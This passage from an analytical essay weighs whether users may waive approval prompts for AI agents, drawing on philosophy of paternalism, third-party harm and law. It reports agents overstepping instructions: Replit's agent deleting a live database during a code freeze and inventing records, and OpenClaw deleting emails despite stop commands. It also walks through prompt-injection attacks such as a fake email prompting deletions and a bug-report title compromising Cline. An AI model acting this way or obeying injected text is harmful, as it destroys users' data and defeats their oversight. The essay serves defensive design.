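A recovery plan might be more useful in an approval request than as grounds for an automatic refusal. *POLAR* includes a setting that prompts the user to confirm, but the paper has no reliable results for it. At the workshop, the office manager could read in the request that the files will stay in the bin until 14 June and that only the owner can restore them after that. She could then decide whether she needs to look through the list. The software should first check that the bin is switched on and that the agent cannot empty it. Otherwise, she could rely on a recovery plan that does not work and approve something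 she would have refused without it.

### What it costs to keep a way back

Storage is usually the smallest cost. At the price in Railway's guide, 100 gigabytes of extra copies would cost the workshop $1.50 a month. Most office files take up little space, but a company that stores video or keeps a full copy of its database every hour would pay more.

Copies of secrets are a greater worry. If the agent deletes a file because it contains a customer's alarm code, a soft delete leaves the code in the bin, where anyone with access can read it. The customer should change the code anyway, since somebody may already have copied it. Amazon's waiting period has a similar weakness for keys kept in a dedicated cluster of machines, because deleting a key does not remove it from the cluster's backups. The customer has to find and delete those separately.

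Under the EU's data protection law, a customer can often require the workshop to erase her personal data without undue delay. A 30-day bin probably causes little difficulty, but a ten-year compliance lock would stop the workshop from deleting files it had no right to keep. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. When a customer asks for erasure, the workshop deletes her key, and nobody can read the locked copies. Amazon's service takes at least a week to delete a key.

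A backup can also make people careless. The office manager may let the agent delete anything because "it's all backed up", without knowing what the backup covers. Railway tells customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere survive if the volume or project is deleted. It does not encourage them to rely on the disaster backups that saved PocketOS. It also considers a backup unverified until somebody has restored it, and recommends regular practice restores. The customer should note how long each restore takes and how old the data are. The workshop could test its backup by restoring the staircase drawings to a spare laptop and opening them.

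A delay can also restrict a user as firmly as a fixed approval does. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous user had deleted a service on Railway and wanted to install it again. The old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit, so Railway would not allow a new one. The user asked whether the volume could be deleted immediately and was told that customers could not do this themselves during the 48-hour grace period. With a fixed approval, the user could have confirmed the deletion and started again within a minute.

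## Whether users may waive a protection meant for themselves

The Railway user who had to wait 48 hours had already decided to give up the old data. The grace period guarded against a mistake by overruling the user's decision about their own property. An approval rule that he cannot switch off does much the same to a sole trader whose agent pays from his account and tidies his files. He bears the loss if something goes wrong, so he may well think he should decide whether to take the risk.

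The same rule can be unobjectionable in an office. The joinery workshop's owner protects his own money when he requires his office manager to approve every payment. The rule is harder to justify when a provider tells the owner that, for his own good, he can't turn the approval off.

### The argument for taking the choice away

The argument for a fixed approval has four premises:

1. People who grant standing permission cannot foresee the cases it will cover.
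2. An irreversible loss leaves them no chance to correct that choice.
3. Asking each time costs little.
4. The provider knows better than the user how often its agent fails.

Users can't easily foresee what they are agreeing to, because one request to an agent can set off many smaller actions, involving services and other agents they have never heard of. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that consent without a clear scope can spread indefinitely. A sole trader who allows "payments" in January is probably thinking of parking and timber, but his permission also covers a subscription the agent takes out in June to finish another job.

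People often agree to things they can't fully foresee. Someone who sets up a direct debit for electricity doesn't know how large February's bill will be, but they know the payee and can cancel, which is usually enough. An agent's permission can also name a payee. The user's inability to foresee each payment is therefore a reason against permitting payments in general, but hardly a reason against permitting an agent to pay one electricity company up to €200 a month.

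Asking users each time is also a poor way to make up for bad foresight. In Yan's experiment, the participants who set rules in advance let 148 out-of-bounds actions through. They approved 133 of these when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. But at most 26 of the group's 140 rules were "allow" rules, so the low count doesn't show that such rules are safe.

The second premise is true by definition, but it proves less than it seems to. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that rational people would accept some restrictions as insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. He stresses that each of these factors matters. Learning chess can be hard to undo, because a keen player won't easily give it up, but it doesn't endanger his way of life. A €12 parking payment is also irreversible, but it is neither far-reaching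 nor dangerous.

The premise therefore supports requiring approval before an agent transfers the sole trader's savings or deletes the only copy of his accounts. A provider can identify serious payments by their amount, but it has no such measure for files, since software may have difficulty distinguishing a folder of irreplaceable photographs from a folder of old screenshots.

Dworkin's seat belt example seems to support the provider's case for an approval rule that users cannot switch off. He calls the seat belt requirement a trivial restriction because it doesn't interfere with driving and, he assumes, greatly reduces the risk of serious injury. But unlike a seat belt, an approval request protects users only if they read it.

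The sole trader would spend four hours a year approving 20 payments a month at a minute each. On the earlier figures, that time is well spent for payments of €2,380 if he catches 90% of mistakes, but not if he catches only 13.6%, as the coding testers did. A defender of fixed approvals can reply that the provider should ask only about large or unusual payments. That would keep the burden small for most people, provided they are available to answer.

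The premise that the provider knows more than the user is the most persuasive of the four, because most users see too few mistakes to work out the error rate. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, made the classic objection that outsiders must rely on general presumptions and are likely to misapply them to individual cases. The provider may know the average error rate, but it doesn't know whether a particular user has a backup or how badly a €500 loss would hurt them.

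Showing users the error rate and letting them decide may not be enough. Dworkin points out that a smoker can know the statistics and still give too little weight to a remote danger, and he admits to neglecting his own seat belt for a similar reason. Even so, he puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever imposes the restriction to show what the harm is and how likely it is, which a provider can't do if it keeps its failure rates secret.

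### Soft and hard paternalism

Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty solely for that person's own good. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether this is ever justified when the person knows what he is doing.

Joel Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when a person makes it with all the relevant facts and without pressure, compulsion or clouded judgement. Soft paternalism permits interference with a harmful choice only when the choice is substantially less than voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with informed, voluntary choices.

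Feinberg and Dworkin draw on an example from Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. An official may pull him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if it isn't certain that he would fall, and he is a sane adult who has heard a warning, Mill thinks he must be free to cross.

A single approval prompt is soft paternalism at most. The sole trader wants to pay the timber merchant, and the prompt stops him briefly in case he is about to pay a thief, but he can still approve the payment. If he has seen and understood the failure rate and decided that his time is worth more to him, a provider that refuses to let him turn off future prompts is overriding a voluntary choice, which is a mild form of hard paternalism.

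Feinberg's standard still lets the provider restrict waivers to some extent. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's later book, *Harm to Self*, requires a choice to be more voluntary the more serious and irreversible the harm. One hurried click on "don't ask again" may be voluntary enough for renaming files but not for unlimited payments. Feinberg would also let a policeman stop a man who is about to chop off his own hand, but would then give the man a chance to show that he is calm, competent and free. By analogy, a provider may make a waiver difficult to get but should not rule it out.

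Arneson goes further and defends hard paternalism. He argues that rights protect interests, and that an infringement can affect those interests a great deal or hardly at all. He considers it fanatical to refuse absolutely to impose a tiny restriction that would prevent an enormous loss. This argument could justify an approval step that users cannot switch off before an agent empties a savings account, though not before it pays a parking charge.

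Both philosophers were writing mainly about the law. A software company cannot fine or imprison anyone, and its customers can leave, so it probably needs less justification for such a rule than a legislature would. That is less true if the few agents that work with a customer's bank all have the same rule.

### Mill's argument about slavery

Mill made an exception to his own principle for contracts by which a person sells himself into slavery. He noted that most civilised countries refused to enforce them, and he agreed with that refusal. We usually respect a voluntary choice because we respect the person's liberty. But someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, so enforcing the contract would defeat the purpose of leaving him free to choose.

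Dworkin thinks part of this argument is wrong, because the man may be right that slavery serves his interests best. From the rest he draws a narrow principle, that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts.

The principle doesn't extend easily to lost files or money. A sole trader who loses €2,380 has fewer options next month, but he still runs his own life. Unlike someone who has sold himself into slavery, he can also withdraw his permission at any time. Mill said his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but he added that life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He even suggested that commitments about money might be the only ones people should never be free to withdraw from. His argument therefore gives little support, at least on money, to a provider that wants to stop users from committing themselves.

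Dworkin also quotes another passage by Mill that is closer to the case of standing permission. In it, Mill trusts people's judgement less when they make an irrevocable decision about what will be best for them in the distant future, before they have any experience of it. A user's decision on the agent's first day to permit a whole year's payments seems rather similar. But Mill was worried about decisions that people can't reverse after they learn from experience that they chose badly, so the passage supports a right to revoke the permission. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined give users this kind of continuing control, but few research systems let users edit or revoke earlier permissions.

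The slavery argument does fit well when the permission would let an agent change its own permission settings, the user's passwords and the ownership of his accounts. If the sole trader gave that permission, a mistake or an attack could leave him unable to withdraw it or any other. Requiring an approval that he can't waive for those actions would protect his power to make every later decision, including whether to give the agent more freedom. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that Claude in Chrome must ask before it changes permission settings, whichever mode the user has chosen.

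### What the user actually loses

If the approval rule can't be switched off, the sole trader can still approve each payment or make it himself, but he can't approve future payments in advance. If he goes into hospital for two weeks, he can't leave the agent to pay whatever bills arrive, though he could ask his sister to do it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) argues in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that making people choose can override their autonomy, not just inconvenience them. People often choose not to choose because they are busy, dislike the decision or expect to make it badly. Someone who delegates is using his autonomy to concentrate on what matters to him, and an institution that insists he choose for his own good is overruling him. On this view, a fixed approval can fail to respect users even though it always lets them decide.

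Sunstein accepts that delegating may be a mistake. A user may lack important information, or give too much weight to the nuisance of a prompt today and too little to a loss next year. But Sunstein sees no general reason to believe people are especially bad at this decision. Since people tend to be overconfident, someone who doubts his own judgement may well be right. A user who knows he never reads prompts properly, and prefers a spending cap, could be making a sensible choice.

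People also restrict their own future choices. Dworkin recalls Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. A sole trader who gets careless late at night could likewise make his agent ask him to approve every payment, and add a 24-hour wait before he can change the setting. He may dislike the rule by the next morning, but he chose it to guard against a weakness he knows he has, and he decided how strict to make it.

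Nobody asked the user about a fixed approval. Yan's participants chose "ask" in most of the rules they wrote, so many people might choose the prompts anyway, but someone can want a prompt without wanting the setting locked. Dworkin bases consent to paternalistic laws on consent to a system of elected government, and users don't elect a provider. Buying a product that clearly advertises its fixed approvals comes closer to Odysseus's order to be tied to the mast, but the comparison doesn't fit a customer who has relied on the setting for a year and loses it in an update.

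### Four users

Suppose a programmer runs an agent on a test machine that she will erase this evening. If the machine really is separate, approvals there protect nothing she values, and her claim to a waiver is very strong. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied took an agent's environment into account when deciding what to permit, and a fixed rule would stop her from doing the same. But PocketOS's agent was also working in a test copy when it found a token that gave it access to the live database. If the programmer's machine holds a similar token, she is wrong to think it is separate, and even a soft paternalist could delay her waiver until somebody had checked.

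A disabled user can need many times longer than other users to answer an approval prompt. Someone who controls a computer with a single switch might need five minutes to read and answer one. At €30 an hour, that time is worth €2.50, not counting pain or tiredness. If one payment in a thousand is wrong and approval has a 90% chance of catching it, approval is worthwhile only when the possible loss is more than about €2,800, compared with €556 for someone who needs one minute.

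He may also be unable to do the job by hand, which could be why he uses an agent. Other people can still do the job themselves if they don't want to go through a fixed approval, but that option would be of little use to him, and a mandatory fingerprint scan could prevent him from using the agent at all. He has as much to lose from fraud as anyone, so he needs other protection, such as a spending cap or a trusted person who can approve actions for him.

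A firm that pays 40 employees at two in the morning can do so without giving its agent standing permission. At five the previous afternoon, the payroll manager approves the exact list of names, accounts and sums. The agent pays overnight if nothing has changed, and holds back any payment whose account number has changed. An approval rule that users cannot switch off allows this if approvals last until morning. The 15-minute approvals in the UT Austin lecture would expire too soon. The firm can also appoint a second person to check the list, which gives the provider less reason to distrust the firm's judgement.

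The case for a fixed approval is strongest when a novice has turned the prompts off in a moment of irritation. He was annoyed and may not have known that the agent can delete files permanently, so his choice was probably not very voluntary in Feinberg's sense. Arneson describes a stricter kind of antipaternalism, under which a competent adult is entitled to act on impulse, but Feinberg rejects it.

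Arneson also argues that a ban on paternalism is unfair because it favours people who choose well, who tend to be better off already. Suppose that 100 people turn the prompts off. Eighty are experts who save €100 a year each, and 20 are novices who lose €300 each. The group gains €2,000 in total, but the novices bear all the losses. If each euro they lose deserves at least a third more weight than each euro the experts save, the waiver does no good overall.

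Keeping the prompts on would help the novice only if he read them, and he turned them off because he was tired of reading them. He would probably gain more from far fewer prompts, a low spending limit and a bin from which he could recover deleted files, all of which would have annoyed him less.

### Whose interests the rule serves

A provider may have its own reasons for requiring an approval that users cannot switch off. If a payment goes wrong, it can point out that the user approved it. It could also require approval for payments through other companies while letting users pre-approve payments through its own service, which would give it more control over where they spend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a restriction is paternalistic only if whoever imposes it acts solely because they believe it will benefit the person. On that definition, many fixed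 approval requirements may not be purely paternalistic.

A rule can be useful even if the provider has mixed motives for it, but those motives weaken the argument from superior knowledge, which relies on users trusting the provider's judgement about their own good. Providers also have an incentive to ask for approval less often, because prompts annoy customers. Futurism complained that the confirmations in OpenAI's Operator undermined the idea of an agent acting for the user. A provider could address suspicion of either motive by publishing how often users refuse each kind of request and how often those refusals prevent a real mistake.

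Frustrated users may also move to a tool with fewer protections. Claude Code's users could loosen its checks without leaving the product, and most did. Suppose a mandatory approval rule cuts the average user's losses from €100 to €40 a year, but anyone who leaves for an agent with no protections loses €300 a year. If more than about 23% of users leave, total losses are higher than without the rule, even before counting the time the remaining users spend on approval prompts.

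How many users would leave is uncertain. Plenty of people put up with their bank's security codes rather than change banks, and a provider that dropped every unpopular safeguard would soon have no safeguards left. The worry is most serious for programmers, who can easily install an open-source agent and remove its checks.

### Waivers with limits

Users who ask for standing permission may still want some protection. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a page in Notion, a note-taking and planning service. The user always says yes, and proposes permission for one kind of action, for selected databases or for the next 30 minutes. Users could see and revoke the permission, and ChatGPT would still ask before destructive actions.

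One post can't show how common this wish is. It also gives little support for letting users waive approval of irreversible actions, since the user wanted to keep that protection. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. Software should therefore not treat 50 clicks on "yes" as permission to stop asking unless the user tells it to.

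People's preferences also vary widely. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues, in which 203 US adults decided what data an imaginary future assistant could share with different apps. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, and people who would share their location with one app refused to share it with another. If choices about payments and deletions vary as much, neither a fixed rule for everyone nor a waiver that covers everything would suit many people.

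*Proactive Service Agents* recommends tying each authorization to an object, a purpose and a duration. Providers could also ask for proof of isolation or delay when a waiver takes effect.

| Limit on the waiver | Example | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Pay the electricity company at its present account, up to €200 a month | A changed account number still brings up a prompt | The user has to set up many permissions |
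| Expiry | Update one customer list for the next 30 minutes | Nobody leaves the permission on for years by accident | An agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes |
| Proof of isolation | Delete anything on a test machine with no live credentials | The agent can reach almost nothing of value | Software can't always verify the isolation |
| Delay | Make payments without asking from tomorrow evening | A moment's annoyance can pass | It doesn't help with an urgent job tonight |

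A narrow scope seems the most useful of these for payments, because it directly addresses the problem of foresight. Expiry helps less than it appears to if people approve renewal requests without reading them. For deletions, a limit on the number of files would protect users more than a time limit.

Mill's remarks on selling poisons suggest how demanding the conditions for a waiver should be. He accepted warning labels and a register recording the buyer, the quantity and the purpose, because they hardly hindered honest buyers. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, since that would make the purchase always expensive and sometimes impossible. A provider could likewise record who waived an approval and for what, and run a quick automatic check for live credentials. Making a programmer apply to the support team for every temporary machine would be closer to requiring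 the certificate.

A delay especially suits the novice. Dworkin proposes an enforced waiting period for suicide, a far graver decision, because people in a temporary state of fear or depression may judge badly. He would not give anyone the power to forbid the choice after that period. Similarly, a day's wait before a payment waiver takes effect would delay the payroll firm only once, and the novice could reconsider when he is no longer irritated.

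The delay would also help if the user never requested the waiver. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) favours letting users write their own rules, but warns that somebody will have to detect and remove malicious ones, such as rules that disable an agent's safeguards. The waiver should be on a screen that the agent can't operate, so that hidden text in an invoice can't make the agent switch off its own approvals. The software should also notify the user at once by another route, such as a text message.

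Dworkin's final principle is that if a less restrictive measure achieves the same end, society must use it, even at great expense. A provider that accepted this would let users waive approval, within limits, for most payments and deletions. It would keep approvals that users cannot switch off only where a mistake could stop the user from withdrawing the agent's permissions. Users should always be able to turn approvals back on immediately.

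## Harm to other people and agents that act against the user's wishes

A sole trader who lets his agent pay parking charges without asking risks his own money. If the joinery workshop's office manager lets an agent publish posts without asking, a post might include a customer's alarm code and lead to a burglary at her home. The customer never agreed to that risk, and the office manager could not agree to it for her. The objection that approval rules are paternalistic doesn't apply here, because the rule would protect someone other than the person it restricts.

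Agents' mistakes have already affected people who had no say in the matter. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Claude Code destroyed an engineer's live website, including a database with years of course data, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Another engineer, Chris Boyd, gave his messaging account to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages to his contacts, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

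### Who should approve when others bear the loss

The earlier formula for approvals, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, shows why a user may turn off a prompt that is worth keeping. Suppose one post in a thousand reveals a customer's private details. Each such post would lose the workshop €200 in goodwill and the customer €5,000, and reading each post before it goes out costs the workshop €0.50. If the office manager catches 90% of these mistakes, the prompt saves the workshop only €0.18 per post, so the workshop would do better to turn it off. When the customer's losses are included, the prompt saves €4.68 per post, more than nine times its cost.

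But the office manager would still answer the prompt. Because the workshop bears little of the loss, she has a reason both to turn the prompt off and to click "yes" without reading it. If she catches only 5% of the mistakes, the prompt saves the workshop and the customer a combined €0.26, about half of what it costs. Many people are careful with customers' details, but they would probably have left the prompt on anyway. Making the prompt mandatory changes things only for users who wanted to turn it off, and they are the least likely to read it.

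An agent that posts for the office manager can copy an alarm code from a file she has never opened, which is a good reason to show her the text before it is published. Someone might object that she can publish the code by hand without having to confirm the post, but she sees what is in a post she types herself. The reason for showing her the agent's text is weaker if software can reliably find and remove such details.

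Other controls often suit these cases better than the user's own approval.

| Who bears the loss | Example | Better control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | A post shows the inside of her house | She approves the draft herself | She may not answer for days |
| The co-owner of a bank account | The agent pays a large deposit from the account | The bank asks both owners | One owner may be unreachable when a bill is urgent |
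| A payee | The agent sends his money to a thief | The workshop has to pay him again | The workshop may not have the money |
| Hundreds of people in a database | The agent deletes their records | The agent cannot change the live database | Somebody else has to make necessary changes |

A second approver is most useful if they are the person at risk, since only that person can consent to the risk. This works for one customer and one photograph, but nobody could ask 1,200 executives to approve each change to a database. A colleague is easier to reach but can't consent for the customer either. The two approvers may also each assume that the other has read the post.

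Liability instead makes the user bear other people's losses. If the workshop had to compensate the customer, its possible loss would rise from €200 to €5,200, and it would have good reason to keep the prompt on and read it. It could also choose a better check than a prompt. However, the customer would be compensated only after the burglary, and only if they could trace the burglary to the post and the workshop could pay.

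It also has to be clear who is responsible. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a speech by Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, who uses the quoted term for companies blaming an algorithm for their own failures. An approval step that users cannot switch off could give companies another excuse, that the user clicked "yes". Crawford wants an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions. A person who approved "Publish post?" did not knowingly approve publishing the alarm code, so the audit record would have to include exactly what the approval prompt showed.

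A prohibition makes sense when the harm is severe and the people at risk can't be asked for their consent. For example, the workshop's software could refuse to publish anything from the file of alarm codes, even if the office manager approves it. This would block almost nothing useful, since there is hardly ever a good reason to publish an alarm code.

### How an attacker uses the user's permission

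An agent can also act against the wishes of the user who gave it permission. Suppose the office manager lets her agent delete emails without asking. An attacker can use that permission without stealing her password:

1. In January, the office manager chooses "always allow", and the software records that deleting emails needs no approval.
2. In June, the attacker sends her an email that looks like an order from an IT department to clear the mailbox.
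3. The agent reads the email while sorting her inbox, mistakes its text for an instruction and requests the deletion.
4. The software finds that the request matches her permission, and deletes the emails.

The software checks the action the agent requests, but it has no record of who told the agent to take it. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

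*Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes Anthropic's test of nearly the same attack on an early version of its browser agent. The email contained a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", with "no additional confirmation required", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks of various kinds succeeded 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% after Anthropic added new defences.

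Those rates are from August 2025, and current agents resist such attacks much better. But Anthropic ran all the tests in the agent's "autonomous mode", in which it asked for few confirmations, so the rates fairly reflect what an attacker could do with permission a user had already given. The email's claim that no confirmation was needed could affect only the model. An approval step in the surrounding software would still have asked the user for confirmation.

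The attacker can also change the permission itself. OpenClaw stores its approval rules in a file on the user's computer, and a single command can turn the prompts off, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If an agent can edit that file, a "never ask" entry might come from the user, an agent trying to finish a job, or an attacker who has misled the agent. The software can't distinguish these cases, so the entry is no longer evidence of what the user chose.

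The approval request that the user sees may itself be false. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reports his warning that an intruder could hide messages from the user or alter the agent's replies before they appear. The intruder could presumably also make a payment to a thief look like one to a timber merchant. The approval request therefore has to reach the user by a route that neither the agent nor its attacker controls.

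### When written instructions fail

Most of the well-known accidents involved no attacker. In one case, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Jason Lemkin had instructed Replit's agent, in a text file in the project, to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He had also declared a "code and action freeze". The agent still ran a database command that deleted his live data.

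The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked because the database looked empty. A model produces such explanations afterwards, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong. The rule was only a written instruction, and the agent had full access to the live data because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the finished app.

Repeating instructions did not help much. Lemkin said he had also given the agent another instruction eleven times in capital letters, apparently not to invent data, but it filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that on 20 July he complained there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products, and that the agent broke the next freeze seconds later.

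Lemkin recovered the data, but heise reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. The demonstration app held real records.

An approval step outside the model would probably have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so any request to change the database would have surprised him. But the request would have had to name the live database and the data at risk, because the command, "npm run db:push", doesn't look like a deletion. Blocking all changes until he lifted the freeze would have been even safer and closer to what he had asked for.

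Replit chose to separate the databases. According to its current documentation, the agent uses a development database and the published app uses another, so the agent's changes don't directly alter live data. This protects the people whose records are in the live database without relying on Lemkin to read anything.

Summer Yue, the safety researcher at Meta, also gave her agent a clear instruction when she asked OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post quoted in Willison (2026). The agent lost this instruction during compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once.

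Her three messages telling it to stop had no effect either. An agent might not act on a message in the conversation, so a stop command, like an approval rule, needs to control the software that runs the tools.

Crawford said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The agent was working in Gmail, which keeps deleted emails for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, and archived emails still exist. Yue could therefore probably recover nearly everything unless the agent had also emptied the bin, but these accounts don't include what she restored.

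OpenClaw already had a feature that could have stopped the deletions. A version of its manual page dated 21 February, *Exec approvals* (2026), describes approval rules on the computer that runs the agent's commands, outside the model, so compaction can't remove them. If Yue had required approval for each command, she would have seen a request to delete emails that she had told the agent not to delete, and would almost certainly have refused.

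The "always" setting would also have required her approval for every search of her inbox, and after 50 prompts she might have stopped reading them. OpenClaw's current manual describes a more selective method. The user can allow a program only with particular inputs, so a rule could let the mail program search freely and require approval for anything else.

After the accident, the agent wrote a "hard rule" in its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule may well make the agent more careful, but like her first instruction, it is text that the agent has to read and follow.

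### The report of 48,000 deleted files

A similar story from September 2026 is much less certain. A developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only source is a Reddit post that is no longer online, and TechRadar uses the word "allegedly".

The account in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* is at least coherent. The developer reportedly told the agent to repair copies of the files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the originals. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the project's saved history, and the developer had no other copy.

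If this happened as described, an approval prompt would probably have made no difference, because the developer wanted the agent to clean the test folder and would have seen a request to do that. The agent seems to have remembered the instruction but misjudged what its cleanup would delete, and the developer could easily have made the same mistake. Running the agent under an account that could read the original files but not change them would have protected them even if the developer had approved the cleanup.

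### A lock that only the user can open

Lemkin and Yue did not want to waive their own rules. They needed software that would make the agent follow those rules, even if they could still change them themselves. The security argument therefore doesn't seem to require an approval rule that users cannot switch off. A rule that only the user could switch off would have served Lemkin and Yue just as well, and would leave other users free to work without prompts.

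Building one takes some care:

- **Storage:** the setting has to be somewhere the agent can't write, such as the provider's servers or a separate account on the computer.
- **Changes:** the user has to confirm a change by a route the agent can't use. A fingerprint on a phone would do, but a code sent to an inbox that the agent reads would not.
- **Direction:** the agent may make the rule stricter but never looser. In OpenClaw, the agent can request more prompting for a particular command than the user's setting requires, but not less.
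- **Failure:** if the software needs an approval and can't reach anyone, it refuses. OpenClaw does this by default.

Such a lock ensures that a permission came from the user, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting that permission, as in the example of the emails. A fixed approval rule protects the user better there, because she has no standing permission to exploit. But if the emails and the money are hers, accepting that risk is again a matter of her own good, and the objection of paternalism returns. If they belong to someone else, the case for restricting her depends on the harm to that person. The risk of hijacking makes both arguments more pressing, but it isn't a third reason to take the choice away from her.

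A narrow permission, such as permission to pay only the electricity company, also limits the damage an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. The attacker could do little worse than make the agent pay the bill twice.

### Users who open the lock

People sometimes remove a safeguard for convenience. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them annoying while an app is changing quickly, and asks how to go back. One reply suggests telling the agent to use a single database, and another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would again expose live data to the agent's mistakes.

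The first suggestion is more worrying. If the agent can undo the separation at the user's request, it might also do so in response to hidden instructions in a web page. The second requires the user to change the connection by hand, so the user is the one making the choice. That choice is reasonable if the app contains only their own test data. If it contains other people's records, the separation protects those people too, and the user has no right to waive that protection for them.

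An attacker can also trick the user into turning off approvals. A fake invoice might include a note that payment will fail unless approvals are off, and a hijacked agent could pass this on as helpful advice. Many users might well comply, since only 8.6% of people in the experiment by Li and colleagues noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent.

A fixed approval would limit the damage if a refusal makes the user suspicious. Suppose an attacker wants ten payments of €500, and the user has a 50% chance of falling for each trick. If one success opens the lock for all ten payments, the average loss is €2,500. If each payment needs a separate approval, and the user shuts down the agent the first time he refuses one, the average loss is only about €500. But a €1,000 spending cap that stays in force while the lock is open would also reduce the average loss to €500, with no prompts for the user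 to answer.

### One mistake in many accounts

Each user sees only one account, while the provider runs the same model in perhaps millions. If an update makes the agent misread a common type of invoice, 50,000 small firms might pay the wrong recipient on the same night. Each firm might have sensibly waived approvals based on an error rate of one in a thousand, but that rate can't be used to predict how many firms will be affected by errors at once.

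One successful attack can spread just as widely. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used Claude to sort bug reports. Anyone could submit a report, and on 28 January 2026 an attacker submitted one with an instruction hidden in its title. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers.

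Requiring approval before the sorting agent installed anything might have stopped the attack at the start. Approval prompts on the users' own machines would have helped less, because the package arrived in an update from a company they trusted. The security firm grith.ai notes that these developers had authorised Cline but had "never consented" to the second agent.

A provider can also use refusals to detect a fault that affects many accounts. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and the coding testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the same rates held for payments, 1,000 prompts about a faulty type of payment would produce about 136 refusals instead of the usual 30. A provider that tracked refusals could then suspend those payments for every account, which would also protect users who had clicked "yes".

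This is a point in favour of approvals, though few people would notice it from a single account. But the provider doesn't have to require approval from everyone, because it needs only a sample of users to answer prompts, and some would volunteer. It could also test each update on a few accounts first, and automatically hold payments when thousands of agents suddenly start paying the same new account.

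## Where the law requires a confirmation that cannot be waived

A provider that makes users approve every payment can drop the rule in its next update, and its competitors don't have to adopt it, but a law would bind them all. Europe and the United States already had rules of this kind for online orders and bank payments before AI agents could make either, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed one specifically for shopping agents.

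A required confirmation is easy to confuse with a right of reversal or a duty of human oversight. A required confirmation blocks a transaction until somebody agrees to it. A right of reversal lets somebody undo the transaction afterwards. A duty of human oversight requires a company to have someone who can watch a system and stop it, but that person doesn't necessarily approve each action.

| Rule | Tool | Who owes it | Can the protected person waive it? |
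|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on errors in automated orders | Reversal | The other party to the deal | No |
| EU order button | Confirmation | The seller | No |
| EU right of withdrawal | Reversal, usually within 14 days | The seller | No, with a few exceptions such as downloads |
| EU proposal for shopping agents with a conflict of interest | Confirmation | The company offering the agent | No |
| EU strong customer authentication | Confirmation | The customer's bank | No, but the bank may use an exemption |
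| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Oversight | The system's provider, with duties for the organisation using it | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Oversight and some confirmations | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Not applicable |

### Mistaken orders in the United States

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, allows two computer programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. US law therefore doesn't generally require a person to approve what an agent buys.

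Section 10 covers errors, such as when a customer who wants one lamp from an online shop types 11. She can cancel the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She also has to tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used them. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes*, as in the model law, the shop can't remove this protection through its terms.

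The rule gives the shop a good reason to add a page saying "You are ordering 11 lamps", because the shop can then usually hold the customer to her order. But the shop has no reason to care whether she reads the page.

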